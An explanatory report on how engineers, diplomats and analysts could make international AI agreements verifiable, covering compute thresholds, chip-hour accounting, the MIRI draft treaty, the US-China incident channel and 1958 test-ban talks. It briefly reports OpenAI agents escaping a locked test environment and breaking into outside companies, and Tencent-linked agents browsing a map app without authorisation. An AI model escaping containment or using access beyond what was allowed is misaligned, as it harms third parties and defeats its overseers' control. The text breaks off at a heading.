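# How engineers, diplomats and policy analysts divide the work of making AI agreements verifiable

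## What an AI agreement needs and who supplies it

An international AI agreement is a promise between states about how they, or the companies on their territory, will develop or use artificial intelligence. It is verifiable to the extent that each state can find out whether the others keep it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) wrote that the political feasibility of these agreements can depend on how verifiable they are. A government that limits its own development or use of AI takes a risk if it cannot check whether its rivals are doing the same.

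Making an agreement verifiable takes both technical and political work. Engineers provide evidence through measurements, records and devices that a suspicious rival can trust. Politicians and diplomats settle what the parties promise, how much doubt about each other they will tolerate, and what follows a breach. Engineers cannot design a sensor without knowing what it must detect and how reliably, and diplomats need to know what sensors can detect, or they may promise something nobody can check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the limits of the engineering. A cryptographic protocol can limit what a record reveals, but it cannot determine how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or whom both will trust to judge ambiguous evidence.

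### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions at once. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings with a large power supply, cooling, and a fast internal network that lets many chips work on one job. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. The chips pass the data through the model and adjust its internal numbers slightly at each step until its output is good enough. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

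The total depends on three quantities:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Suppose one chip performs at most 10^15 operations a second, a round figure. A run of 10^26 operations would take that chip at least 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. Ten thousand chips working together could finish it in just under four months, and a hundred thousand in less than twelve days.

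An outside monitor can use the same formula to work out the most a site could have computed in a given period. The monitor needs to know how many chips the site has and how fast they can run, but nothing about the model. The site with ten thousand chips can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in thirty days, so it cannot have completed a run of 10^26 by itself in that month. Over a year it could have completed three, but the monitor can't tell from the chip count whether it did or was used to answer customers' questions instead.

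Daley gives the physical reasons for starting with compute. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is an industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain, all of which make it hard to hide. But the same cluster may also serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an inspector who comes to count chips could also see much that the host has good reason to conceal.

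Compute is also only a proxy for what governments worry about, which is what a model can do. They count operations because operations can be measured.

### A rule to work with

Two states could agree on a single rule: each declares in advance any AI training run above 10^26 operations and allows monitoring of the run. This rule adapts a reference case that Daley set out in August 2026. In his version, the United States and China prohibit any run above a specified quantity of computation on covered chips unless the state declares it in advance and the run is monitored. Daley leaves the quantity open. We use 10^26 because it makes the arithmetic easy, not as an estimate of where danger begins.

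The rule lets either state train a model as large as it likes, provided that it gives notice, and in return each gets warning of what the other is doing. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capability, but still useful because it reduces the harm a surprise can do. A state has little incentive to join, however, if it believes that a short lead could become lasting and decisive, since warning its rival would weaken that advantage. Daley assumes that the two states share an interest in warning and does not claim to have shown it. Limiting the agreement to two states is also a simplification, because third countries host chips and cloud companies rent them out across borders.

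Under the rule as Daley sketches it, each state passes a law that binds its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters. Those companies generate records of chip use that nobody can alter without leaving traces. A technical secretariat, the permanent expert staff that runs monitoring under an agreement, receives a narrow selection of the records and compares them with chip inventories and other data. If it finds a discrepancy, it asks for managed access, an inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. The two governments agree beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what happens if one occurs.

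This report distinguishes monitoring, verification and enforcement, terms that people often use interchangeably. Monitoring is collecting data, such as chip counts, logs and power supply readings. Verification is gathering and weighing evidence on whether a party keeps to the agreement, so it includes monitoring. Enforcement is whatever the parties do to prevent, stop or penalise a breach. If a meter records that a data centre drew full power for three months, that is monitoring. If the secretariat compares the reading with the declarations and concludes that the site probably hosted an undeclared run, that is verification. If the other state then suspends market access, that is enforcement. Enforcement can also be technical, as when a chip stops working without a valid licence, which is one reason the work can't be split simply between engineers who monitor and politicians who enforce.

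The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party or body that checks it. Under the example rule, each state is the prover for its own data centres and the verifier for the other's. This gives each government some reason to limit its demands in negotiation, since any intrusive measure it demands will also apply at home.

### The people

Three kinds of engineer matter most. Hardware engineers know what a chip or a nearby device can record about the work passing through it, and how someone with physical access and a large budget might tamper with the hardware. Security engineers look for ways to defeat a system before an opponent does, and here the opponent could be a host trying to cheat or an inspector trying to spy. Machine-learning engineers know how training runs work, so they can tell whether a large run could be disguised as several small ones and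 how much capability a given amount of compute is likely to produce.

Diplomats negotiate the text under instructions from their government, and they are usually the first to learn which demands will make the talks fail. Policy analysts turn political aims into options and rules, and explain technical limits to decision-makers. They need to know enough about engineering and politics to notice when a proposed rule cannot be measured, or when it can be measured but no minister would sign it. Political leaders have the final responsibility for accepting or refusing the result.

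Other groups contribute at particular stages. Lawyers draft the obligations and fit them into national law. Intelligence services contribute national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence), which work without the other side's help. They also guard secrets that an inspection might expose. Inspectors visit the sites. AI companies own most of what the inspectors would want to see, so a diplomat may be offering access to a building the state doesn't own. Daley points out that states would make the commitment, while laboratories, cloud providers, chip manufacturers, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies would carry out much of it, each with its own secrets and incentives.

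### A first allocation of the work

Each person has to pass on their work in a form the next person can use. An engineer cannot build anything from a minister's wish to "keep AI under control" until someone turns it into a checkable claim, a narrow statement that evidence can confirm or refute, such as "these chips ran no training this month". Similarly, a designer can use the political decision on how much undetected cheating is tolerable, called the standard of adequacy, once someone has turned it into a detection target. This target sets numbers for the size of breach to detect, the probability of detecting it, the time allowed and the acceptable rate of false alarms.

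The table lists the tasks and a first guess at who does each one, to be tested against cases from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control.

| Task | Who decides | Who advises | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a political aim into a rule | Political leaders, through their diplomats | Policy analysts, machine-learning engineers, lawyers | A checkable claim and the proxy behind it |
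| Deciding how much cheating must be detectable | Political leaders | Intelligence services, engineers, policy analysts | A detection target |
| Building the tools | Engineers | AI companies, inspectors | A device or method with known error rates |
| Testing the tools with the other side | Engineers of both states, within limits their governments set | Security engineers outside the project, intelligence services | A tested device and a shared record of its failures |
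| Agreeing on access | Political leaders and diplomats | Security engineers, AI companies, intelligence services | A procedure for managed access |
| Dividing the rule between law, annex and manual | Diplomats and lawyers | Engineers, inspectors | A text, with a way to change each part |
| Putting engineers and negotiators on one team | The head of the delegation | Diplomats, engineers, policy analysts | Instructions that both groups can work from |
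| Choosing whether tools or talks come first | Political leaders | Policy analysts, engineers | A timetable for both |
| Judging a suspected violation and enforcing the agreement | Political leaders | Technical secretariat, inspectors, intelligence services | A finding with its degree of confidence, then a response |

Some of the table's entries already look doubtful. The third row has engineers build the tools, but a designer who must choose between a device that detects more and one that reveals less is making a political choice, even if no one in the ministry knows about it. The second row lets leaders set the detection target, but a target that no instrument can meet has no effect, except perhaps to give opponents of the agreement an argument. The steps also do not always follow the order of the rows, since a failed test can require everyone to revisit the wording of the rule.

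### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, people inside the AI companies asked for both kinds of work in a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing such development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as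 momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the statement's list of signatories, recorded 1,134 people on the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Within days Willison gave the total as 1,324. The signatories were a small share of all staff, about 10 per cent at Anthropic and 3 per cent at OpenAI, according to a rough count that thezvi quotes, which uses staff totals from LinkedIn. The list carries weight because of its senior signatories, who include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

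The signatories did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta are...*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that they do not want a pause but want the option of one later, with support from a third party. They also did not ask for any particular tool, and probably would not have agreed on one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather the laboratories design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might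 do more harm than good, but signed because a plan seemed better to him than a panicked response to a crisis.

Some outsiders found the request too modest. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that the statement was "softpedaling" the danger. His criticism is fair, since the statement warns only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", but fewer senior people would probably have signed a blunter statement.

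The statement describes a problem that calls for verification, though it does not use the word. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might be safer if all slowed down but any company that slows down alone loses ground. A promise to slow down does not change that unless the others can check it. According to Nolan, experts say this is why the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. In his comment on signing, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI also called for the capacity for "credible, verifiable international coordination". In September a group of state legislators, in a text on the New York State Assembly website (2026), called on all frontier laboratories to set up a pacing framework "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". Neither the signatories nor the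 legislators specified who should negotiate, who should build the means of checking, or which task has to come first.

### What is in force

No AI agreement with international verification was known by late November 2026, so evidence on how to divide the work has to come mostly from other fields. Such verification may still be possible, since Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

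The closest thing to a binding AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but not the size of training runs. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June, but signing does not make a state a party. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council member states, and in September only the European Union had ratified it, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). If it takes effect, a conference of the parties will monitor how they carry it out but will have no power to impose sanctions.

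The United States and China have put less in writing. The dialogue and incident channel they announced in September have no means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks* adds that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. An engineer who wanted to help verify it would first have to ask what counts as a major operation and what a human has to do to be involved.

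## Turning a political aim into a rule that can be checked

The understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November is still only a political aim. To turn it into a rule, negotiators would have to name an act that the agreement requires or prohibits, write a checkable claim, and work out what evidence could test it. They would then have to list the data that each party must declare, so that inspectors can compare the evidence with it.

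The table does this for the example rule and for a promise of "no training on these chips, only use of finished models". States might make this promise if they want to keep the AI they have without building anything stronger.

| Step | Declare large training runs | Use finished models only |
|---|---|---|
| Political aim | No surprise from a rival's much stronger model | Today's AI stays in use, and nobody builds a stronger one |
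| Act | Each state must declare any run above 10^26 operations in advance and allow monitoring | Nobody may train a model on the listed chips |
| Checkable claim | "Apart from the declared runs, no training run in our country passed 10^26 operations this year" | "In March these chips ran only models on the agreed list" |
| Observable evidence | Number and speed of chips, records of what they did | Connections between chips, data flowing in and out |
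| Data to declare | Sites, chips at each site, start date and planned size of each large run | Identity and location of each chip, network layout, list of finished models |

Negotiators give up part of the aim as they go down the table. The example rule doesn't cover stolen models or smaller runs that use a cleverer method, though either could also surprise a state. Negotiators accept this gap because inspectors can check for large runs.

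They also have to decide what counts as one run. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and a few months later trains it further with another 6 × 10^25. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but together they exceed it. Engineers can count the stages together or separately, and can warn that companies will split their runs if the stages are counted separately. The length of notice is a more political decision, since agreeing to a week's warning is different from agreeing to three months'.

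To verify the example rule, inspectors must show that no undeclared large run took place anywhere in a country, which no instrument can observe directly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, break such a claim into smaller ones. Inspectors locate the AI chips, set aside the sites that could not support a large run, and check that each remaining site has too few unexplained chip-hours (hours of work by one chip) for such a run. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations needs at least 28 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 chips has 43 million in ninety days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did in 16 million of those hours, the remaining 27 million are too few for an undeclared run of that size. But two such sites could share a run, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across the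 country.

"Finished" is the hardest word to define in the promise about finished models. Companies keep adjusting models after release to correct errors or block newly discovered misuses, and many of these adjustments involve a small amount of training. Banning all such training would also ban repairs, but if the states exempt repairs, a company that wants to cheat will call its training a repair. Some training is also hard to recognize. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the successful attempts then shape its internal numbers. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, so for long stretches the run looks like ordinary use.

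To distinguish using a model from training one, Scher and Thiergart find it especially promising to limit the data that can flow in and out of a small group of chips, such as 128. Text answers can get out, but the group cannot efficiently exchange the much larger updates that training across many groups requires. Inspectors would need physical access but not access to the code. At 10^15 operations a second each, 128 isolated chips would take 25 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but only about 90 days to complete one of 10^24. Inspectors could therefore conclude that the chips took no part in a very large run, but not that they did no training, as the diplomats wanted to establish. The diplomats then have to rewrite the claim as "no large training run" or ask the host for more access, such as to the code.

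### What a rule can limit

Scher and Thiergart organise their report around three policy goals: locating AI chips, verifying that known chips are not doing a large training run, and verifying that tests of a model are authentic. They chose these goals to illustrate the available methods and do not claim that the goals are the best ones. They write that states might ideally restrict dangerous development itself, perhaps by requiring international approval of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). The field does not yet understand AI safety well enough for that, so they use training compute as a stand-in.

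A rule on the location of chips shows politicians who could train a large model and gives them a way to notice smuggling, but it doesn't restrict how anyone uses the chips. Engineers have a lot to observe, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host let them in. Future chips could prove roughly where they are by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, as long as nobody extracts the secret key each chip uses to identify itself. Before any of this, someone has to define "AI chip", as US export controls already do, and manufacturers can then design a chip that falls just below the threshold.

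A limit on training compute gives politicians a single number to set and does not affect most companies. Engineers can calculate how much computing a site could have done and check its records against that figure. Scher and Thiergart warn that once states prohibit large runs, anyone who breaks the ban will probably do so covertly and may spread the work over many places. A single site with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each have the same total, although slow links between them would slow the run down. Inspectors may therefore have to watch fairly small data centres, which politicians may not expect when they agree to a rule about giant ones.

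If politicians limit the type of workload, they can stop the training of new models while hospitals and businesses keep using AI. Engineers then have to classify the work on each chip, even if a state tries to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult with outside measurements such as power consumption, but more feasible if the host gives temporary access to its code, because engineers could then collect correctly labelled examples.

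A limit on research covers the ideas that make training cheaper, which inspectors cannot find by counting chips. Engineers can observe little of this research, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard. States would have to rely more on interviews and whistleblowers, which is work for investigators and lawyers more than for hardware engineers. Scher and Thiergart expect these methods to be effective and see strong precedent for them.

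A rule on tested capabilities comes closest to what governments worry about. For example, they could prohibit any model that can attack a power grid without human help. Engineers can observe how a model performs in a test, but they must also confirm that it is the same model the company uses, that neither side learns the other's secrets, and that the test measures the right thing. Scher and Thiergart expected basic tools for the first two tasks soon, though perhaps not on chips that could withstand an attack by a state, and they thought the science of evaluation was in its early stages. Testing a finished model also comes late, because by then someone could steal it.

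A first agreement would probably have to cover both the location of chips and the compute used for training, since inspectors cannot rule out a large training run on chips they do not know about. Politicians can make up for some missing tools by granting more access, because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready.

### Why the threshold ages

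Training compute is a good guide to what a model can do only while training methods stay the same. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and better data, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, again a round figure. After three years, a company could match an old 10^26-operation run with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the example rule would not require it to tell anyone. To keep the same warning, the two states would have to halve the threshold every year.

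A company can also get more out of a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each question. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in a typical design each token takes roughly two operations for every internal number in the model. A model with 10^11 such numbers uses about 10^14 operations to write an answer of 500 tokens. If it first writes 500,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, it uses about 10^17, a thousand times as many, and often does better on difficult problems. The training total is the same in both cases, so lowering the threshold does little about this. States would need a further rule on the compute used to run a model, or on what the model can do in tests. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that states might in future have to focus on the use of models, or on the later stages of training.

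The threshold can also come to cover too many training runs. As companies buy more chips, runs above 10^26 operations become routine, and a secretariat that receives a declaration every week learns less from each one.

Machine-learning engineers at the inspected companies are likely to notice these changes first, because they know how much compute their latest models took to train. But their employers may prefer to leave an outdated threshold alone, so the secretariat needs its own machine-learning staff, who could run the same tests every year on models whose training compute they know. Intelligence services may also notice a foreign model that is much better than its declared compute would suggest.

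Governments have to decide whether to change the threshold. A lower threshold brings more companies under monitoring and lets each country see more of the other, and governments can't use an estimate of efficiency to settle whether that is worth it. They could let the secretariat adjust the threshold within agreed limits, or put it in an annex that they can amend faster than the treaty.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

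Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made these choices for a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft published in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to postpone artificial superintelligence, potentially for decades. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. States would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10^22 (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

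Some of the reasoning behind these numbers is technical, and other engineers could dispute it with data. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, two models near the frontier when they wrote, so the ban would begin a little below models already in use. They expect a model trained at the Strict Threshold to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. They also judge that verification is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

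The choice of 10^24 does not follow from these estimates. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they recommend a low threshold because they think the harm from a high one would be massive. They consider even a ten per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They concede that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI, give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information. A government that gave more weight to those drawbacks could accept every technical estimate in the draft and still choose 10^26.

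The number chosen also determines how hard the engineers' work will be. A site with ten thousand chips needs almost four months for a run of 10^26 but only 28 hours for one of 10^24, so with the lower number inspectors would have to account for its use almost day by day. A site with a hundred chips would need 32 years for 10^26, so inspectors could reasonably ignore it, but it could reach 10^24 in under four months.

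Scher and colleagues also propose that states prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Banning research into better algorithms would keep the compute threshold useful for longer, but the ban's definition is much harder to apply than a numerical limit. For example, a method that halves the cost of training a chatbot saves a company money but also lets it train a stronger model on the same chips, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the ban covers it.

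The draft allows the thresholds to be changed during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, while a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues let a small number of parties make changes so that the coalition can respond quickly. But if both council members have to agree, either could block a lower threshold by disputing the technical body's estimates.

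### An incident channel without a definition

In September 2026 the United States and China announced an institution before agreeing on definitions. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials made plans for an AI incident line public before Trump and Xi met in Washington, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry then said that the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the White House described the outcome similarly but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and said that the leaders had agreed to use that name.

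By the American account, the governments had agreed on a name for the technology but had not publicly defined an incident. The White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel, what information each side would share or when the channel would open, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). It also did not disclose who would staff the channel or how fast they would have to respond, according to the Peruvian newspaper La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026). Trump told reporters he did not want to "open it up" with China because the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That leaves his officials little room to agree on what to share.

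Experts have proposed several triggers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests notifying the other side when an autonomous AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause grave physical damage or heavy economic losses, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible subjects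 for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

These proposals would lead to different decisions in real cases. In October, cyber investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). Tencent acknowledged some unintended web browsing during evaluations of other developers' models but said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. If only serious harm counts, Beijing would probably have had nothing to report. If unauthorised access counts, its duty to report would depend on whether the agents had permission to use the app and which country its servers were in.

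Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because they would then have to agree on which of those to pass on. He expects this to need dedicated technical staff. A checkable claim for the channel might be: "We reported every case in which an AI agent from our country entered a computer in yours without permission, within 24 hours of learning of it." The victim could use its logs to disprove this. Without such a claim, a government that hears nothing can't tell whether the other side has broken its promise or merely understands "incident" differently.

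Scholars at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with links to China's Ministry of State Security, have been working on the same problem. Before the September summit Li Yan, who heads its institute for technology and cybersecurity, proposed that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together (Li Yan, in *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*). Liu Chong, who directs another CICIR centre, went further in an article of 28 September (summarised in *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, on the Vietnamese site Báo Mới). He argued that AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, and that the two countries should track how risks change and agree on a level of response for each stage. To do that, they need a shared understanding of how much autonomy makes a model dangerous, when its behaviour counts as a security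 incident, and when developers should slow or stop training.

Liu's approach would go out of date more slowly than a single number, and neither country would have to share model parameters or adopt the other's policies. But both would still need an observable sign that a risk had moved from one level to the next. His proposal also serves a Chinese interest, since he wants more disclosure from American companies, most of whose advanced models are closed to outsiders.

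The governments had already held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, and they could draw on existing work to define their terms. Tsinghua University and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues since 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. One participant, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, called in September for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He wants to prevent the two countries from using the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

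Announcing the channel first made some sense, because negotiations over a definition might have ended with no channel at all. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate, VOA reported. A hotline can be useful without a rule about when to call, since either side can call about anything that worries it. But the example rule needs a threshold from the start, because companies cannot declare runs above a threshold that nobody has chosen.

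Officials were supposed to work out the details of the channel at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Bessent also expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. At the summit, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content, timing or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

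In an interview reported by Reuters, Bessent described the military understanding in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An AI system that chose a target by itself in a small skirmish would violate the broader wording but perhaps not the narrower one. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

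In early December Trump and Xi were days from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Their militaries had discussed crisis communications in Washington a month earlier and were still working on a separate memorandum on preventing accidents. No agreed definition of an AI incident had become public.

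## Deciding how much cheating must be detectable

If two states have adopted the example rule and agree on what counts as one run, they still have to decide how much undetected cheating they will tolerate. Engineers need this standard of adequacy before they can set a detection target. A system that catches almost any undeclared run within a day costs more and exposes more of the host's secrets than one that will probably catch a very large run within a month. The states cannot determine by measurement which of the two is good enough.

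The governments that tried to ban nuclear tests between 1958 and 1963 faced the same problem and never settled it. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reconstructs the talks from the negotiating records and interviews with most of the American scientists involved.

### What the experts were asked in 1958

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts from East and West study how to detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first refused because he considered a test ban a political rather than a scientific matter, but he agreed in May. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Several countries sent scientists, but Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes it as in effect a conference between the Soviet Union and the West.

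US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American scientists to treat their task as a "purely scientific technical job" and did not expect them to need political guidance. As an example, he said they might find that an imperfect system still gave a 75 per cent chance of catching an evasion, but he didn't say whether that would be enough. Jacobson and Stein found that nobody told the delegation what risk the United States would accept or what status its report would have. The State Department sent only junior advisers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

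The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. But a test deep underground leaves no debris at the surface, so a distant observer can detect only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. Western scientists trusted just one way of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake makes it move down first at some stations. Background noise can hide this first motion when the signal is weak. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which released the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT (1.7 kilotons).

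### Three networks for three standards

To design a network of seismic stations, the experts needed to know the smallest explosion it had to identify, and with what probability. They had no instructions on either, so each proposal was based on its own assumptions about both.

| Proposal | Stations | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet delegation | 100 to 110 | By a Western estimate, identifies 5% of explosions of 1 kiloton, 50% at 5 kilotons and 90% at 20 kilotons |
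| Harold Brown and Richard Latter, two young American physicists | About 650 | Identifies 90% of explosions of 1 kiloton |
| William Penney, head of the British scientists | About 170 on land, plus ships | Recognises as natural 90% of continental earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few at 1 kiloton |

All three calculations could be right, since each assumed a different standard. James Fisk, who chaired the American delegation, suggested a report that listed all three networks with their strengths and limits, which would have left the choice to governments. His Soviet counterpart, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only a report with one network. According to Jacobson and Stein, Fisk then tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the risk in Penney's version acceptable, but got no assurance. On 11 August the two sides agreed on a network much like Penney's anyway.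 The only wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval was about flights to collect air samples.

Even at 5 kilotons, Penney's network would leave between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for explosions. Inspectors would have to visit some of the sites, but the experts did not settle who would decide when to send them.

The experts concluded that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, with certain capabilities and limitations. Calling it "effective" was already a political judgment, since a network that misses most 1-kiloton tests is effective only for a government that can tolerate such tests. Their text, which the UN Secretary-General circulated as the *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958), became a political document almost at once. Eisenhower called the finding "a most important conclusion" and offered to negotiate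 a control system on the basis of the report. Penney's figure of 170 to 180 stations then remained the fixed basis of the talks for three years. Henry Kissinger, then an academic, complained that autumn that the United States had to make a critical policy decision "although only its technical aspects had been fully explored". Even the technical aspects had not been fully explored, because the experts had barely discussed how a state might hide a test.

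### New data and the big hole

In October 1958, just before the diplomats met, the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, in the Hardtack II series. The seismic records showed that first motion was harder to read than the experts had thought, and that about twice as many earthquakes as they had thought matched an explosion of a given size. On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that Penney's network would now work reliably only down to about 20 kilotons, and that keeping the limit at 5 kilotons would require more stations and more inspections.

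Wadsworth presented the data without a proposal. Jacobson and Stein explain that Washington had apparently never agreed on a threshold, so officials had no policy to revise when the evidence changed. Some in the State Department also feared that any proposal the agencies could agree on would be demanding enough to end the talks. Tsarapkin suspected that the data were a pretext for sending ten times as many inspection teams. He also argued that political negotiations need a fixed basis because someone can always discover something new. His point about negotiations is reasonable, but following it would have tied the treaty to conclusions drawn from one explosion.

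Then Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how to muffle a test. If a state explodes a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock flexes and springs back instead of crushing, and much less energy leaves as seismic waves. Latter calculated that this "decoupling" could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. A panel under the scientist Lloyd Berkner thought a state could probably reduce the apparent size of an explosion about tenfold, so that a 50-kiloton test would look like one of 5 kilotons.

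At the 1958 conference, the physicist Hans Bethe had presented a paper that purported to prove decoupling impossible. Late in 1959 he helped Latter present the theory of decoupling to the Soviet scientists. He recalled that they seemed stunned, because the idea implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the Soviets eventually accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. The Americans planned a cavity for a test of only 0.1 kilotons at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they did not have to keep the work secret.

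Nobody on either side could say how likely such a deception was. A cautious official could still assume the factor of 300 and a perfectly concealed cavity, and conclude that no network would ever be good enough.

### Three inspections or seven

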